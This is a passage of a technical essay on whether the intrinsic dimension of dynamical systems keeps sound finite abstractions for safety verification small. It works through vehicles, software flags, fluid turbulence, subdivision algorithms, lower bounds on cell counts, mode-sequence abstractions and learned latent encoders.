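Using balls instead of grid cells changes the count only by constant factors. The sum can exceed the joint dimension only for irregular sets, where the limit in the definition does not exist.

A vehicle's state might have four variables: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. At ten cells per axis, the abstraction needs 10,000 cells, which is trivial. Each additional vehicle that moves independently adds four dimensions and multiplies the count by 10,000, so ten vehicles have 40 dimensions and need 10⁴⁰ cells.

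This happens even if each vehicle's dimension really is low. Suppose each vehicle has 1,000 sensor readings but only four dimensions, a 250-fold reduction. Ten vehicles have 10,000 readings and 40 dimensions, so the ratio of d to n is unchanged. But the number of cells depends only on d, and d is now ten times larger.

The problem would probably not show up in data, because Eckmann and Ruelle's formula limits the dimension estimated from a million samples of the ten vehicles to twelve.

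Real vehicles are not quite independent, since two of them cannot occupy the same spot. This constraint removes a region from the joint state space but does not lower its dimension, so two cars in an otherwise empty car park still need eight coordinates between them.

### Switches, contacts and software

Like the twenty doors, forty independent on-off flags have dimension zero, but they have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 × 10¹².

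Estimating the dimension from samples doesn't recover the number of settings either. In a sample of a million random settings of the forty flags, a setting's two nearest neighbours typically differ from it in five or six flags, so the ratios of their distances are close to 1 and TwoNN returns a dimension of about 20. At ten cells per axis, that would give 10²⁰ cells, and dimension zero would give one, while the flags have about 10¹² settings.

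Contact between objects is a common source of discrete states. A robot hand with twelve possible contact points has up to 4,096 contact patterns, and its motion can follow different equations in each. Geometry rules out many of these patterns, and the positions of the fingers determine much of the rest, so contacts don't always need extra cells. Software state is more likely to need them, because fault flags, operating modes and queued messages can differ while every physical coordinate is the same. If the robot that Reed and colleagues compressed to two dimensions also had a controller with forty independent flags, its abstraction would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ cells instead of 100.

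In real software, not every flag can vary freely, so the set of reachable combinations may be much smaller than the full set. In *Properties of State Spaces and Their Applications*, Pelánek analysed 120 reachable state spaces from models of communication protocols, controllers, puzzles and similar systems. Each process in a model usually had fewer than 255 distinct local states. A typical step changed one to four entries of the state, and a state had about three possible successors on average.

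Even these small local numbers allow an enormous number of combinations. Five processes with 100 local states each have 10¹⁰. If such a model had 150,000 reachable states, only about one combination in 67,000 would be reachable. But Pelánek doesn't report this fraction for his models. He also selected models with fewer than 150,000 reachable states because the analysis was computationally demanding, so his collection can't show how large reachable sets usually are.

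The graph of transitions does contain evidence of independence between processes. When two processes can each take a step without affecting the other, both orders lead to the same final state, and the four states involved form a diamond in the graph. Diamonds were common in models that averaged more than two successors per state. Partial order reduction uses them to explore only some of the equivalent orders. Independence makes the joint state space large, but it also lets verifiers avoid exploring all of it, and this saving does not come from a low dimension.

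Pelánek also ran random walks on the models, with about ten times as many steps as the model had states. The walks visited anywhere from less than 3 percent of the states to all of them, so a long log of a discrete system may contain very few of its reachable states.

### Fluids and other extended systems

Neighbouring regions of a fluid constantly push on each other, and this coupling might keep the joint dimension from growing with the fluid's size. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos that originally described phenomena such as flame fronts. Its state is a curve over a loop of length L. Long waves gain energy, short waves lose it, and a nonlinear term transfers energy between them.

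A curve has infinitely many points, so the ambient dimension is formally infinite. But mathematicians have proved that the long-term solutions lie in an inertial manifold, a smooth set of finite dimension that attracts trajectories exponentially fast. This proof supports premise 1 much more strongly than any estimate from samples, although it doesn't show that the dimension is small.

In *Hyperbolicity and the effective dimension of spatially-extended dissipative systems* (2008), Yang, Takeuchi and colleagues counted the dimensions from the equation itself. They followed small disturbances along a trajectory and computed Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which disturbances grow or shrink in different directions. A finite number of directions interact with each other, while disturbances in all the others die away. The number of interacting directions is their estimate of the effective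 dimension.

A follow-up, *Hyperbolic decoupling of tangent space and effective dimension of dissipative systems* (2011), found that this number grows in proportion to the length L, at about 0.43 per unit. The most unstable wave is about 8.9 units long, so each stretch of that length adds roughly 3.8 dimensions. At L = 100 there are about 11 such stretches and 43 dimensions, close to the 40 for ten independent vehicles with four variables each. Although neighbouring stretches are coupled, the dimension still grows as it would for independent parts.

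Autoencoders, networks that compress a state and reconstruct it, give the same numbers from data alone. Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, start with a latent space larger than necessary. They add extra linear layers and a penalty on large weights, which together push the network to use as few latent directions as it can, and count the directions in which the compressed states still vary. For lengths of 22, 44 and 66 they find 8, 18 and 28 dimensions, and the variation drops by more than ten orders of magnitude after the last one. *Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025) repeats the method at these three lengths with consistent results.

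On the same data, Levina and Bickel's estimator gave 3.99 dimensions instead of 8, and 7.00 instead of 18. At ten cells per axis, the estimate of 7.00 implies 10⁷ cells, but 18 dimensions require 10¹⁸. A system with many parts can therefore look low-dimensional only because a standard estimator underestimates its dimension.

Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni (2026), in *A model for the dimension of the inertial manifold*, offer an explanation for the linear growth. A wave with wavenumber k (the number of radians it completes per unit length) gains energy in proportion to k² and loses it in proportion to νk⁴, where ν is the viscosity. They assume that the dynamics need every wave up to the wavenumber at which total gain and total loss balance:

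∫₀^(k_d) (k² − νk⁴) dk = 0, which gives k_d = √(5/(3ν))

The waves that fit on a loop of length L have wavenumbers spaced 2π/L apart, and each needs two numbers, such as a height and a phase. The dimension is therefore about

d ≈ 2 · (L/2π) · k_d = (L/π) · √(5/(3ν))

They checked this formula against the latent-space size at which autoencoders' reconstructions stopped improving, and against counts from Lyapunov exponents.

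| Length L | Viscosity ν | Formula | Autoencoder | Lyapunov count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 9 | 8 ± 1 | 8.0 ± 0.3 |
| 44 | 1 | 18 | 19 ± 1 | 18.5 ± 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 41 | 42 ± 5 | 41.0 ± 1.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 82 | 90 ± 5 | 83.0 ± 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 130 | 130 ± 10 | 132.7 ± 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 411 | 410 ± 10 | 410.9 ± 5.0 |

Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni stress that their argument is heuristic and does not bound the dimension. But three quite different methods agree closely, which is rare in this field, and in all of them the dimension grows with length. The dimension also rises when viscosity is lower, because finer waves persist in the same space.

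Turbulent fluids are harder to reconcile with low dimension. Keefe, Moin and Kim (1992), in *The dimension of attractors underlying periodic turbulent Poiseuille flow*, simulated a small section of weakly turbulent flow between two walls. They estimated the attractor's dimension with a standard formula that adds Lyapunov exponents, from the largest down, until the sum falls to zero. The estimate is the number of exponents added, including a fraction of the last one. A coarse simulation gave a lower bound of about 352. By comparing the exponents at finer resolutions, they argued that the true value was about 780. A grid with only two cells per axis would need about 10²³⁵ cells to cover 780 dimensions.

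Three decades later, *Dynamics of a data-driven low-dimensional model of turbulent minimal Couette flow* (Linot and Graham, 2023) modelled turbulence between two moving plates with fewer than 20 variables, where a full simulation needs about 100,000. The models follow the true flow for a short time and reproduce important long-term averages. *Dynamics of a Data-Driven Low-Dimensional Model of Turbulent Minimal Pipe Flow* (2024) reports similar results for flow through a pipe.

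These results do not refute the figure of 780, because the flows are different and both recent studies use a minimal flow unit, the smallest region that can sustain turbulence. That region corresponds to one part of an environment. Linot and Graham note that the flow becomes more complex as the region grows. Zeng and colleagues also point out that a model can reproduce many properties of a flow with fewer variables than the flow's manifold has dimensions. In *high (dimensional) life*, Predrag Cvitanović, a physicist who studies turbulence, still listed the dimension for pipe flow as unknown in 2024 and guessed "at least 100?"

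*Estimating the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor dimension* (Cleary and Page, 2025) provides better evidence for slow growth. Cleary and Page trained autoencoders on a two-dimensional fluid in a box of fixed size while raising the Reynolds number, which measures how weak viscosity is relative to the forces that drive the flow. Above a Reynolds number of 40, their estimated dimension grew roughly as the cube root of the Reynolds number, whereas the proven upper bound grows slightly faster than the 4/3 power. At these rates, a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number multiplies the estimated dimension by about 2 and the bound by more than 20.

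The cube root is uncertain, partly because the average reconstruction error rose from about 0.5 percent at a Reynolds number of 40 to 3.5 percent at 400, so the networks may have missed more of the flow as it became more turbulent. Cleary and Page also add 16 to every estimate to account for 16 symmetric copies of each state. This makes the relative growth look slower than it is, because sixteen copies of a set have the same dimension as one copy and need at most sixteen times as many cells. The box also stayed the same size, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an environment gains parts.

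For three-dimensional turbulence, *Lyapunov spectrum of forced homogeneous isotropic turbulent flows* (2019) cites a theoretical estimate that the dimension grows as (L/η)³, where L is the side of the box and η is the size of the smallest eddies. Doubling the side would multiply the dimension by eight.

All these figures also describe long-term behaviour, which some extended systems may take too long to reach. In *Are Attractors Relevant to Turbulence?*, Crutchfield and Kaneko argue that the time before a system settles can grow faster than exponentially with its volume, even when each part alone would be periodic. A safety proof has to cover the states the system passes through before it settles, and the attractor's dimension does not limit the dimension of that set of states.

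### When the parts move together

Strong coupling can still keep the joint dimension far below the sum of the parts' dimensions. Zeng and colleagues analysed a reaction–diffusion system with two chemical concentrations at each point of a 101 by 101 grid, so its state consists of 20,402 numbers. If every point oscillated independently, the phases alone would give 10,201 dimensions. But the points settle into a single rotating spiral that repeats exactly, so the system's states form a closed curve of intrinsic dimension 1. The autoencoder correctly used two latent numbers, because a closed curve can't fit on a line without overlapping itself.

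Coordination could do the same for the ten vehicles. If nine of them copied the leader's motion exactly at fixed distances, the leader's four variables would determine the state of all ten, and 10,000 cells would be enough instead of 10⁴⁰. But real followers make small errors. If each of the 36 follower variables could fall into either of two cells for a given state of the leader, the count would be 10⁴ × 2³⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁴. That is far below 10⁴⁰, but about 69 billion times the count for perfect coordination. The low dimension is useful only if the errors are small compared with the cells, and someone would have to prove that they stay small.

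The atmosphere has low dimension in a more limited sense, within some regions and over a finite time. Patil, Szunyogh and colleagues measure this with the bred-vector dimension in *Using Large Member Ensembles to Isolate Local Low Dimensionality of Atmospheric Dynamics*. They compare a forecast with several slightly altered versions of it after a finite time, within one region of the globe. The dimension is low if the differences point in only a few directions. Physics Today's *all data on the weather map are not equal* describes a global map of this statistic, made from real forecasts by the US National Weather Service, that shows regions of both low and high dimension.

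The number of altered forecasts limits such measures. Oczkowski uses a closely related one, the ensemble dimension, in *Mechanisms for the Development of Locally Low Dimensional Atmospheric Dynamics*. It can't exceed the number of forecasts, so five forecasts give a dimension of at most 5. It also measures how forecasts spread around one state of the weather, not how many states the weather can have. Patil and colleagues themselves call the atmosphere as a whole extremely high-dimensional.

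Local low dimension is still useful when the work can be done one region at a time. *Exploiting Local Low Dimensionality of the Atmospheric Dynamics* (Ott, Hunt and colleagues, 2002) uses it to reduce the computation needed to correct forecasts. A verifier could similarly try checking each region separately, but would then have to prove that the regions cannot combine to produce an accident. Local low dimension would help much less with a single grid over the whole globe, because the dimensions of weakly linked regions add up.

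Premise 1 requires d to be much smaller than n, and the evidence supports this in almost every case, including turbulence, where several hundred dimensions replace tens of thousands of variables. But a grid is small enough to compute only if d is below about six or eight, which is a much stronger requirement. The evidence supports it for single mechanisms and for larger systems whose parts stay closely synchronized, provided that they also have few discrete modes. The evidence does not support it for traffic with independent drivers or for large turbulent flows. A low dimension would not be enough for a robot whose software has many independent flags, because the flags combine into many discrete modes.

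## Does the size of an abstraction follow the intrinsic dimension?

Even if the states of a system lie on a low-dimensional set, the argument also requires a way to build cells only on that set, without first constructing the full grid and discarding most of it. The best evidence that this is possible comes from mathematicians' work on computing attractors.

### Splitting and discarding boxes

Dellnitz, Hessel-von Molo and Ziessler (2015), in *On the Computation of Attractors for Delay Differential Equations*, use a subdivision algorithm that Dellnitz and Hohmann introduced in 1997. It works like this:

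1. Cover the region of interest with a few large boxes.
2. Split every box into smaller ones.
3. Keep a box only if the system can move into it in one step from some point in the current boxes. Discard the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the boxes are small enough.

The squaring rule, restricted to states from 0 to 0.6, shows why the number of boxes stays small. Squaring a number in this range gives at most 0.36. The first split makes two boxes, and the algorithm keeps both. The second makes four, and the algorithm removes the box from 0.45 to 0.6 because no state squares to a value in it. The remaining states are below 0.45 and square to at most about 0.2, so the next round removes more boxes. Over six rounds the algorithm keeps 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 boxes, while a uniform grid with cells as narrow as the last box would have 64.

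The boxes close in on the attractor, which here is the point 0. By the third round, the algorithm has discarded both the starting states and the dangerous states of the earlier safety example, so the remaining boxes are not enough for a safety proof.

A related method, the continuation algorithm, suits verification better. It takes some initial boxes, adds every box that the system can enter from them in one step, and repeats until there are none left to add. *Revealing the intrinsic geometry of finite dimensional invariant sets* (Gerlach, Koltai and Dellnitz, 2019) describes a version that starts around an unstable equilibrium. A verifier could start it from the boxes that contain the allowed initial states. The computation required would depend on how many boxes the system can reach, and the algorithm would not store the rest of the grid.

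### From infinitely many dimensions to seven

Dellnitz and colleagues apply subdivision to systems for which a full grid is impossible. In a delay differential equation, the rate of change depends on the present value and on the value some fixed time ago. Predicting the future requires the whole curve of values over the delay, so the state space has infinitely many dimensions, although the attractor can still have very few.

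They replace the curve by k numbers, for example its values at k equally spaced times. A theorem by James Robinson guarantees that, for almost every choice of what to record, different states on the attractor give different lists of numbers, provided that

k > 2(1 + σ)d

Here d is the box-counting dimension and σ is the thickness exponent, which measures how hard it is to approximate the attractor with flat, finite-dimensional spaces. Gerlach and colleagues consider it reasonable to take σ as zero, which leaves k > 2d. The factor of 2 appears because a collision involves two different states that agree on all k numbers. Pairs of states form a set of dimension 2d, so when k is greater than 2d, there is typically no such pair. The theorem also limits the dimension of the set of states that repeat after only a few steps.

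The algorithm then runs on lists of k numbers. For each list, the program reconstructs a curve, uses the equation to evolve it forward in time, and records k numbers for the new curve.

The convergence proof also requires that the starting box contain the entire recorded copy of the attractor, and that any point that moves into the limiting set already belong to it. The second condition holds if the map on k numbers is invertible. The reconstructed map can have fixed points that the real system lacks. To remove them, Dellnitz and colleagues run the equation for longer before each recording, and prove that the false parts disappear in the limit if the attractor draws in all nearby states.

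They computed three examples. Five numbers were enough for a modified Wright equation, where the boxes formed a two-dimensional surface bounded by a periodic orbit, and for a delayed version of the Arneodo system, whose surface contains a Möbius strip. They used seven for the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of blood production. Their simulations suggested a dimension of about 2, for which k = 5 would be enough if σ is zero, but they also mention that the dimension is probably above 2.6, which requires k to be at least 6, so using seven allows for that error. But the condition requires an upper bound on d beforehand, and estimates from data are often too low.

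Dellnitz and colleagues conclude that the effort of computing an object depends essentially on the object's dimension, not on the dimension of the space that contains it. The box counts that Gerlach and colleagues report support this. The table is based on the assumption that each round of splitting halves each box along one axis, taking the axes in turn. Raising the number of parts per axis to the power in the last column gives the number of boxes. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky rows cover the states that grow from small disturbances to a flat curve, on loops shorter than any measured earlier.

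| System | Axes | Parts per axis | Cells in the full grid | Boxes kept | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackey–Glass | 7 | 512 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5,023,208 | 2.5 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length about 12 | 7 | 256 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,181,433 | 2.5 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length about 13 | 7 | 32 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1,180,913 | 4.0 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length about 18 | 5 | 512 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 181,443 | 1.9 |

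For Mackey–Glass, the algorithm keeps about one cell in two trillion. The second and third rows are more informative because they have almost the same number of boxes. At length 12, Gerlach and colleagues expect a two-dimensional set, and 1.18 million boxes divide each axis into 256 parts. At length 13, they find a dimension of four, and about the same number of boxes divides each axis into only 32 parts. The power in the last column is a rough guide to the dimension because it also includes the constant factor, but in every row it is far below the number of axes.

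None of these covers is sound, however, because the programs test sample points instead of whole boxes. Dellnitz and colleagues use a fixed number of random test points in each box and keep a box only if at least one of the resulting points lands in it. If real states enter a box but no test point does, the program deletes the box, and later rounds never restore it. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Gerlach and colleagues followed 100,000 starting points for 800 time units, checked their positions every 0.2 time units, and added each box that contained one. This cover is based on about 400 million sampled points, but it can still miss boxes that real states enter.

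With an ordinary differential equation of known form, a verifier could make the abstraction sound by replacing the test points with guaranteed bounds. Delay equations are harder because the program reconstructs each curve by interpolation, and a proof would have to bound the interpolation error too. The experiments show that the number of boxes can follow the intrinsic dimension, but not how much computation a sound version would need.

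### How few cells could any abstraction have?

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer looked for a limit that applies to every abstraction, no matter how the cells are chosen. They treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression, which stores data only approximately. The encoder maps a starting state to its cell, and the decoder maps that cell to all the paths that the abstraction allows from it. With few cells, the code is short but the allowed paths spread far from the real trajectory.

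They call this spread distortion. For a real trajectory ξ with l states and a set Ω of allowed paths, it is

D(ξ, Ω) = the largest value of (1/l) · ‖ξ − ξ′‖² over all paths ξ′ in Ω

so the worst path counts. They then average D over the starting states, using a probability distribution that the user chooses. If ε is the square root of this average, their theorem implies that

number of cells ≥ C · ε⁻ⁿ

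where C depends on the dynamics and on the number of steps l, but not on ε.

The exponent comes from comparing volumes. The possible trajectories form an n-dimensional set, because the n coordinates of the starting state determine the whole trajectory. Any piece of this set that fits inside a ball of radius ε has volume at most a constant times εⁿ, so the number of such pieces needed to cover the set is at least its total volume divided by that bound. The full proof replaces the total volume with the entropy of the trajectories, which equals the logarithm of the set's volume if the trajectories are evenly distributed over the set. Dynamics that pull nearby states apart enlarge the set, which raises the entropy and therefore the number of cells.

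The theorem assumes that the state space fills all n dimensions, so it does not directly cover systems confined to a lower-dimensional set. But the coding theorem behind the proof applies to smooth sets of any dimension m inside a larger space, and so does the comparison of volumes. If trajectories never leave a smooth set of dimension d, the same reasoning should give a lower bound of order ε⁻ᵈ on the number of cells, though that many cells may not be enough. This bound is an inference that Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer don't state, and it does not cover fractal attractors, which aren't smooth.

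Because the bound concerns an average, rare states hardly affect it. Suppose the state space has width 1 and the user wants ε = 0.01, so the average squared error must be at most 0.0001. If one starting state in a million falls in some unusual region, an abstraction could put that whole region into a single cell and add at most 0.000001 to the average. The abstraction would still be sound, so it would raise false alarms about the region but miss no accidents. But if the danger is in that region, the proof fails there, and making it succeed can take far more cells than the bound.

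Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer suggest a uniform distribution over starting states when nothing else is known. This weights unusual regions by their volume, so a small region containing a dangerous state still gets little weight.

They also compared the bound with ordinary grids for a nonlinear system with three variables. With 10 to 100 cells per axis, the average distortion was generally about 100 times the bound. For three variables, the bound on the number of cells scales as distortion to the power −3/2, so if the bound is attainable, a better abstraction could reach the same accuracy with up to 1,000 times fewer cells. Even then, the number of cells would still grow as ε⁻³.

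One of their examples appears to avoid the exponent. Suppose a system settles to a single resting point, and a function V, which behaves like the squared distance to that point, falls to at most a times its previous value at every step. They divide the state space into N + 1 nested shells according to V and allow transitions only inward from one shell to another, except that the innermost region can lead to itself. If a = 1/4, so that the distance at least halves at each step, nine shells are enough to bring the long-run error below 0.01 of the starting radius, whether the system has two variables or 2,000.

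This does not contradict the lower bound, because the constant C shrinks as the number of steps grows. After enough steps, the system has spent nearly all its time close to the resting point, so the large early errors have a negligible effect on the time average. The shells can be used to prove that the state never moves outward and eventually comes close to rest. However, they cannot be used to show that the system avoids an obstacle on one side, because each shell completely surrounds the resting point.

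### One dimension and a billion cells

The constant C can be very large even when the dimension is 1, if the dynamics pull states apart. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer show this with the doubling map. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4.

One number determines the whole trajectory, so the set of trajectories is one-dimensional for any l, but its total length grows with l. For l = 3, the set consists of four straight segments with a total length of √21, or about 4.6. In general, it has 2ˡ⁻¹ segments with a total length of √((4ˡ − 1)/3), which roughly doubles with each extra step.

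Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer worked out the best possible abstraction exactly. With M cells, where M is a multiple of 2ˡ⁻¹, the smallest achievable average distortion is

7(4ˡ − 1) / (36 · l · M²)

Setting this equal to ε² and solving for M gives

M = (1/ε) · √(7(4ˡ − 1)/(36l))

The number of cells grows as 1/ε, as it should for dimension 1. But it also grows almost as fast as 2ˡ. For a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the counts are roughly:

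| Steps in the trajectory | Cells needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 30 | 860 million |

A cell of width 0.001 contains starting states up to 0.001 apart. After ten doublings those states can be anywhere, so a useful prediction over a longer period needs narrower cells from the start. The intrinsic dimension doesn't reflect this need.

How much this matters for safety depends on the requirement. A single cell is enough to prove that the state stays between 0 and 1. If the allowed starting states fill an interval of width 0.1, they spread over the whole range within four steps. After that, the system could hit an obstacle anywhere in the range, and no abstraction can prove otherwise. The abstraction needs exponentially many cells when the starting state is known very precisely and the requirement depends on where the system will be many steps later. A controller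 that keeps correcting the state would remove much of the difficulty, but the system would then no longer be one that moves nearby states apart.

### Waiting for the set to become thin

If a system draws states together, its reachable set becomes easier to cover over time. The low-dimensional argument can then hold even when the allowed starting states fill all n dimensions.

In a system with 26 variables, the same number as in the robot of Reed and colleagues, each variable might start anywhere within 1 of its central value. If cells extend 0.01 either side of their centres, each variable needs 100 cells and the whole set needs 100²⁶, or 10⁵². If the spread then halves at every step in 24 of the directions and stays the same in the other two, after seven steps the spread in the 24 directions is 1/128, or about 0.008, which fits inside one cell. Only the other two directions still need dividing,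 so the count is 100², or 10⁴.

As with the sheet of paper, the set keeps its full dimension, here 26, and the count falls only because the thickness drops below the cell width. The useful measure for an abstraction is therefore the number of directions in which the set is wider than a cell, which can be small even when the intrinsic dimension is high.

The 10⁴ figure assumes the cells are aligned so that the set lies within a single cell in each of the 24 thin directions. If a cell boundary runs through the set in each of those directions, the set touches two cells per direction and the count rises to 10⁴ × 2²⁴, or about 1.7 × 10¹¹. To avoid this, a verifier has to centre the cells on the thin set, which requires knowing where the set is.

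Disturbances are a bigger problem. Let r be the half-width in one of the shrinking directions. Each step multiplies r by a factor λ, here 1/2, and then a disturbance pushes the state by up to w in either direction:

rₜ₊₁ = λrₜ + w

The half-width stops changing when r = λr + w, which gives

r* = w/(1 − λ)

Subtracting r* from both sides of the recursion shows that the distance from r* shrinks by the factor λ at every step, so the half-width approaches r* from any starting value. With disturbances of up to 0.02, the half-width settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04. That takes four cells in each of the 24 directions instead of one, for a total of 10⁴ × 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ cells.

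| Steps | Cells, no disturbance | Cells, disturbance up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁵² | 10⁵² |
| 1 | 6.0 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 3 | 5.4 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10³² |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 10⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| In the limit | 10⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |

A disturbance of 2 percent of the original half-width therefore multiplies the final count by almost 300 trillion. Faster contraction would not solve the problem, because even if each step erased all the previous spread, the new disturbance would leave a half-width of 0.02, which needs two cells per direction. Reducing the disturbance to 0.005 would work, because the half-width would then settle at 0.01 and one cell per direction would be enough again.

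The verifier could also make the cells four times wider in the 24 shrinking directions, which brings the count back to 10⁴. The abstraction could then no longer distinguish states less than 0.08 apart in those directions. The wider cells may produce a false alarm if they contain an unsafe state just outside the thin set, but not if the nearest unsafe state is far away.

Neither change helps with the first seven steps. A safety proof has to cover these too, and the grid needs between 10¹¹ and 10⁵² cells for most of them. An alternative is to enclose the whole reachable set at each of these steps in a single large box, which takes only 52 numbers to describe in 26 dimensions, and check that no box contains an unsafe state. The check fails if an obstacle lies inside a box, even if no trajectory hits it. The proof would then need many smaller boxes, at least around the obstacle.

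### Using past inputs as states

When a system contracts in every direction, its abstraction doesn't need cells. Suppose a controller chooses one of m modes at each step, such as which heater is on. *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) describes the property that makes cells unnecessary, incremental stability, which means that two trajectories that receive the same modes converge, whatever states they started from. The effect of the starting state gradually fades, so the recent modes are enough to determine roughly where the system is now.

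Girard, Pola and Tabuada built finite models of such systems in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008), where each abstract state stands for a group of real states. In *Mode Sequences as Symbolic States in Abstractions of Incrementally Stable Switched Systems*, Le Corronc, Girard and Goessler instead made each abstract state a list of the last N modes. A transition deletes the oldest mode and adds the new one at the end. The model therefore has mᴺ states, and n does not appear in this formula.

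For example, suppose there are two modes and the distance between trajectories halves at each step. Two runs that start a distance 1 apart and follow the same sequence of seven modes end up less than 0.01 apart. The 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences therefore locate the state to within 0.01, whether the system has two variables or 2,000.

This construction also connects the size of the model to the intrinsic dimension. If the distance shrinks by a factor λ per step, a precision of η takes about log(1/η)/log(1/λ) steps. The number of sequences is then about

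(1/η) raised to the power log m / log(1/λ)

The system's possible long-run states fit inside this many small balls, so their box-counting dimension is at most log m / log(1/λ). With two modes and λ = 1/2, this bound is 1. Here the abstraction's size does follow a bound on the intrinsic dimension, and the bound comes from the equations, not from samples.

*Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (Zamani, Abate and Girard, 2014) extended both approaches to systems with random noise and compared them on a model of a building with six rooms and two heaters. At most one heater is on at a time, so there are three modes. Sequences of 13 modes gave 3¹³ = 1,594,323 states at a precision of 1 degree. The grid could not achieve that precision with the same time step. Even at a coarser precision of 2.8 degrees, it would have needed about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ states.

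The grid is so large partly because rounding to the nearest grid point acts like a disturbance at every step. Without noise, rounding errors of up to η per step add up to at most η/(1 − λ), by the same recursion as before, a version of which Zamani and colleagues solve in their proof. If the system contracts slowly, 1 − λ is small and the grid has to be much finer than the precision it achieves. In a second example, with just two variables, they needed 9,310,320 grid states for a precision of 1.2 on a region measuring 10 by 8, although the computer took only 22 seconds to build the model.

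Zamani and colleagues also give a criterion for choosing between the methods. Long mode sequences need fewer states than a grid if mλⁿ ≤ 1, or equivalently if log m / log(1/λ) is at most n. The building doesn't meet this criterion, because its λ is about 0.89 per step, which makes this ratio 9.6, and it has only six variables. Mode sequences still need far fewer states in practice, because the criterion ignores constant factors. The paper's constants imply that a grid with the same rounding error would become smaller only for sequences of more than about 43 modes, when both models would have over 10²⁰ states. So the building's model is small mainly because the required precision is modest, not because its dimension is low.

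The guarantee for the building is also weaker than behavioural inclusion. Zamani and colleagues bound the average distance between the real temperatures and the model's under random noise, so the distance in an individual run can be larger. For systems without noise, Le Corronc and colleagues prove that the model and the system match each other's trajectories to within the chosen precision. A safety check on the model is then sound if it treats every state within that distance of an unsafe state as unsafe.

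The starting state also matters, because the recent modes don't determine where the system is until N steps have passed. Zamani and colleagues therefore require the initial state to be close to one that some sequence of modes would have produced from a fixed reference state. In the building, they start every room at 11.7 degrees, roughly where 13 steps with both heaters off would lead. A building that started at 30 degrees would need a separate argument for the time it takes to cool down.

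A later variant, *Safety Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems using Discretization-Free Multi-Resolution Abstractions*, allows sequences of different lengths, so a user can have high precision in some places without using long sequences everywhere. But the number of states still depends on the number of modes, whatever lengths are chosen. A larger building with ten heaters that switch on and off independently would have 1,024 modes, and sequences of length 13 would give about 1.4 × 10³⁹ states. The state explosion would then come from the inputs instead of the state variables.

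## Can a sound abstraction be built in a learned low-dimensional space?

Dellnitz and colleagues used a theorem to justify replacing a curve with five or seven numbers. The theorem gives no guarantee for a trained encoder, which may map states with different futures to the same point.

### Latent points with several successors

Reed and colleagues give a small example of such a merger, with two variables:

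next x = x + y

next y = 0.1x − y

Suppose an encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next sum is (x + y) + (0.1x − y) = 1.1x, which z does not determine. For example, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but their next values of z are 1.1 and 0, respectively.

If x and y each range from −1 to 1, the successors of z = 1 are every value from 0 to 1.1, and the successors of z = 0 are every value from −1.1 to 1.1. The latent dynamics are therefore set-valued. A network that predicts a single next value of z would output a value near the middle of the range, and an abstraction built from its predictions would lack most of the transitions it needs.

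Smaller cells removed the false loop in the squaring example, but they do not help here because even the single point z = 0 has successors across more than half of the latent space. If an encoder discards a variable that affects the next step, we may be able to prove very little with a sound abstraction in its latent space, at any cell width.

### From an encoder to a finite model

Reed and colleagues work without the system's equations. They start from a data set of states and next states, a domain, a goal region and some unsafe regions. They look for starting states from which the system is certain to reach the goal without leaving the domain or entering an unsafe region. Their method has five steps.

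1. Train an encoder whose outputs are all convex functions of the state, with extra restrictions on its layers.
2. Work out which latent points could belong to the unsafe regions, and which can belong only to the goal.
3. Learn the set of possible successors of each latent point.
4. Divide the latent space into cells and add every transition that the learned sets allow.
5. Run a model checker and translate the result back to the original states.

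The restrictions in step 1 are meant to ensure that the states sharing a latent point form one connected piece. If the dynamics are continuous, their successors then form one piece too, and an interval can enclose it without much waste. The restrictions don't quite guarantee this, because the function log(1 + eˣ) + log(1 + e⁻ˣ) satisfies all of them but has the same value at the separate points x and −x. Reed and colleagues also suggest checking that the encoder's matrix of derivatives has full rank, which would rule out this function because its derivative is zero at x = 0. If the states form separate pieces, step 3 becomes less accurate but remains sound, because the interval also covers the gap between the pieces.

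For step 2, they draw 500,000 random points from an unsafe region and encode them. They expand the smallest convex set containing the encoded points by a margin ε, and treat every cell that touches the expanded set as unsafe. A cell may count as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can be encoded into it, so they start from the encoded goal points and remove the expanded image of everything else. One extra abstract state represents everything outside the latent domain, and no transition leads back from it.

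Step 3 uses Gaussian process regression, a standard method that fits a function to data and reports, at each point, a prediction and a measure σ of its own uncertainty. The ordinary version predicts one value per point. Reed and colleagues add a hidden coordinate c, so that the next latent point is a function of z and c together, and they train a network to infer c from the full state. In the example above, c could simply be x, and the next latent point would be 1.1c. Letting c run through all its allowed values gives the whole set of successors. The error of each prediction is at most

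σ · √(B² − d\*)

where B is an upper bound on the size of the true function, in a norm that also penalises roughness, and d\* is a correction that can safely be zero. For each cell, the program collects the predictions for every z in the cell and every c, expands them by this error, and adds a transition to every cell they touch.

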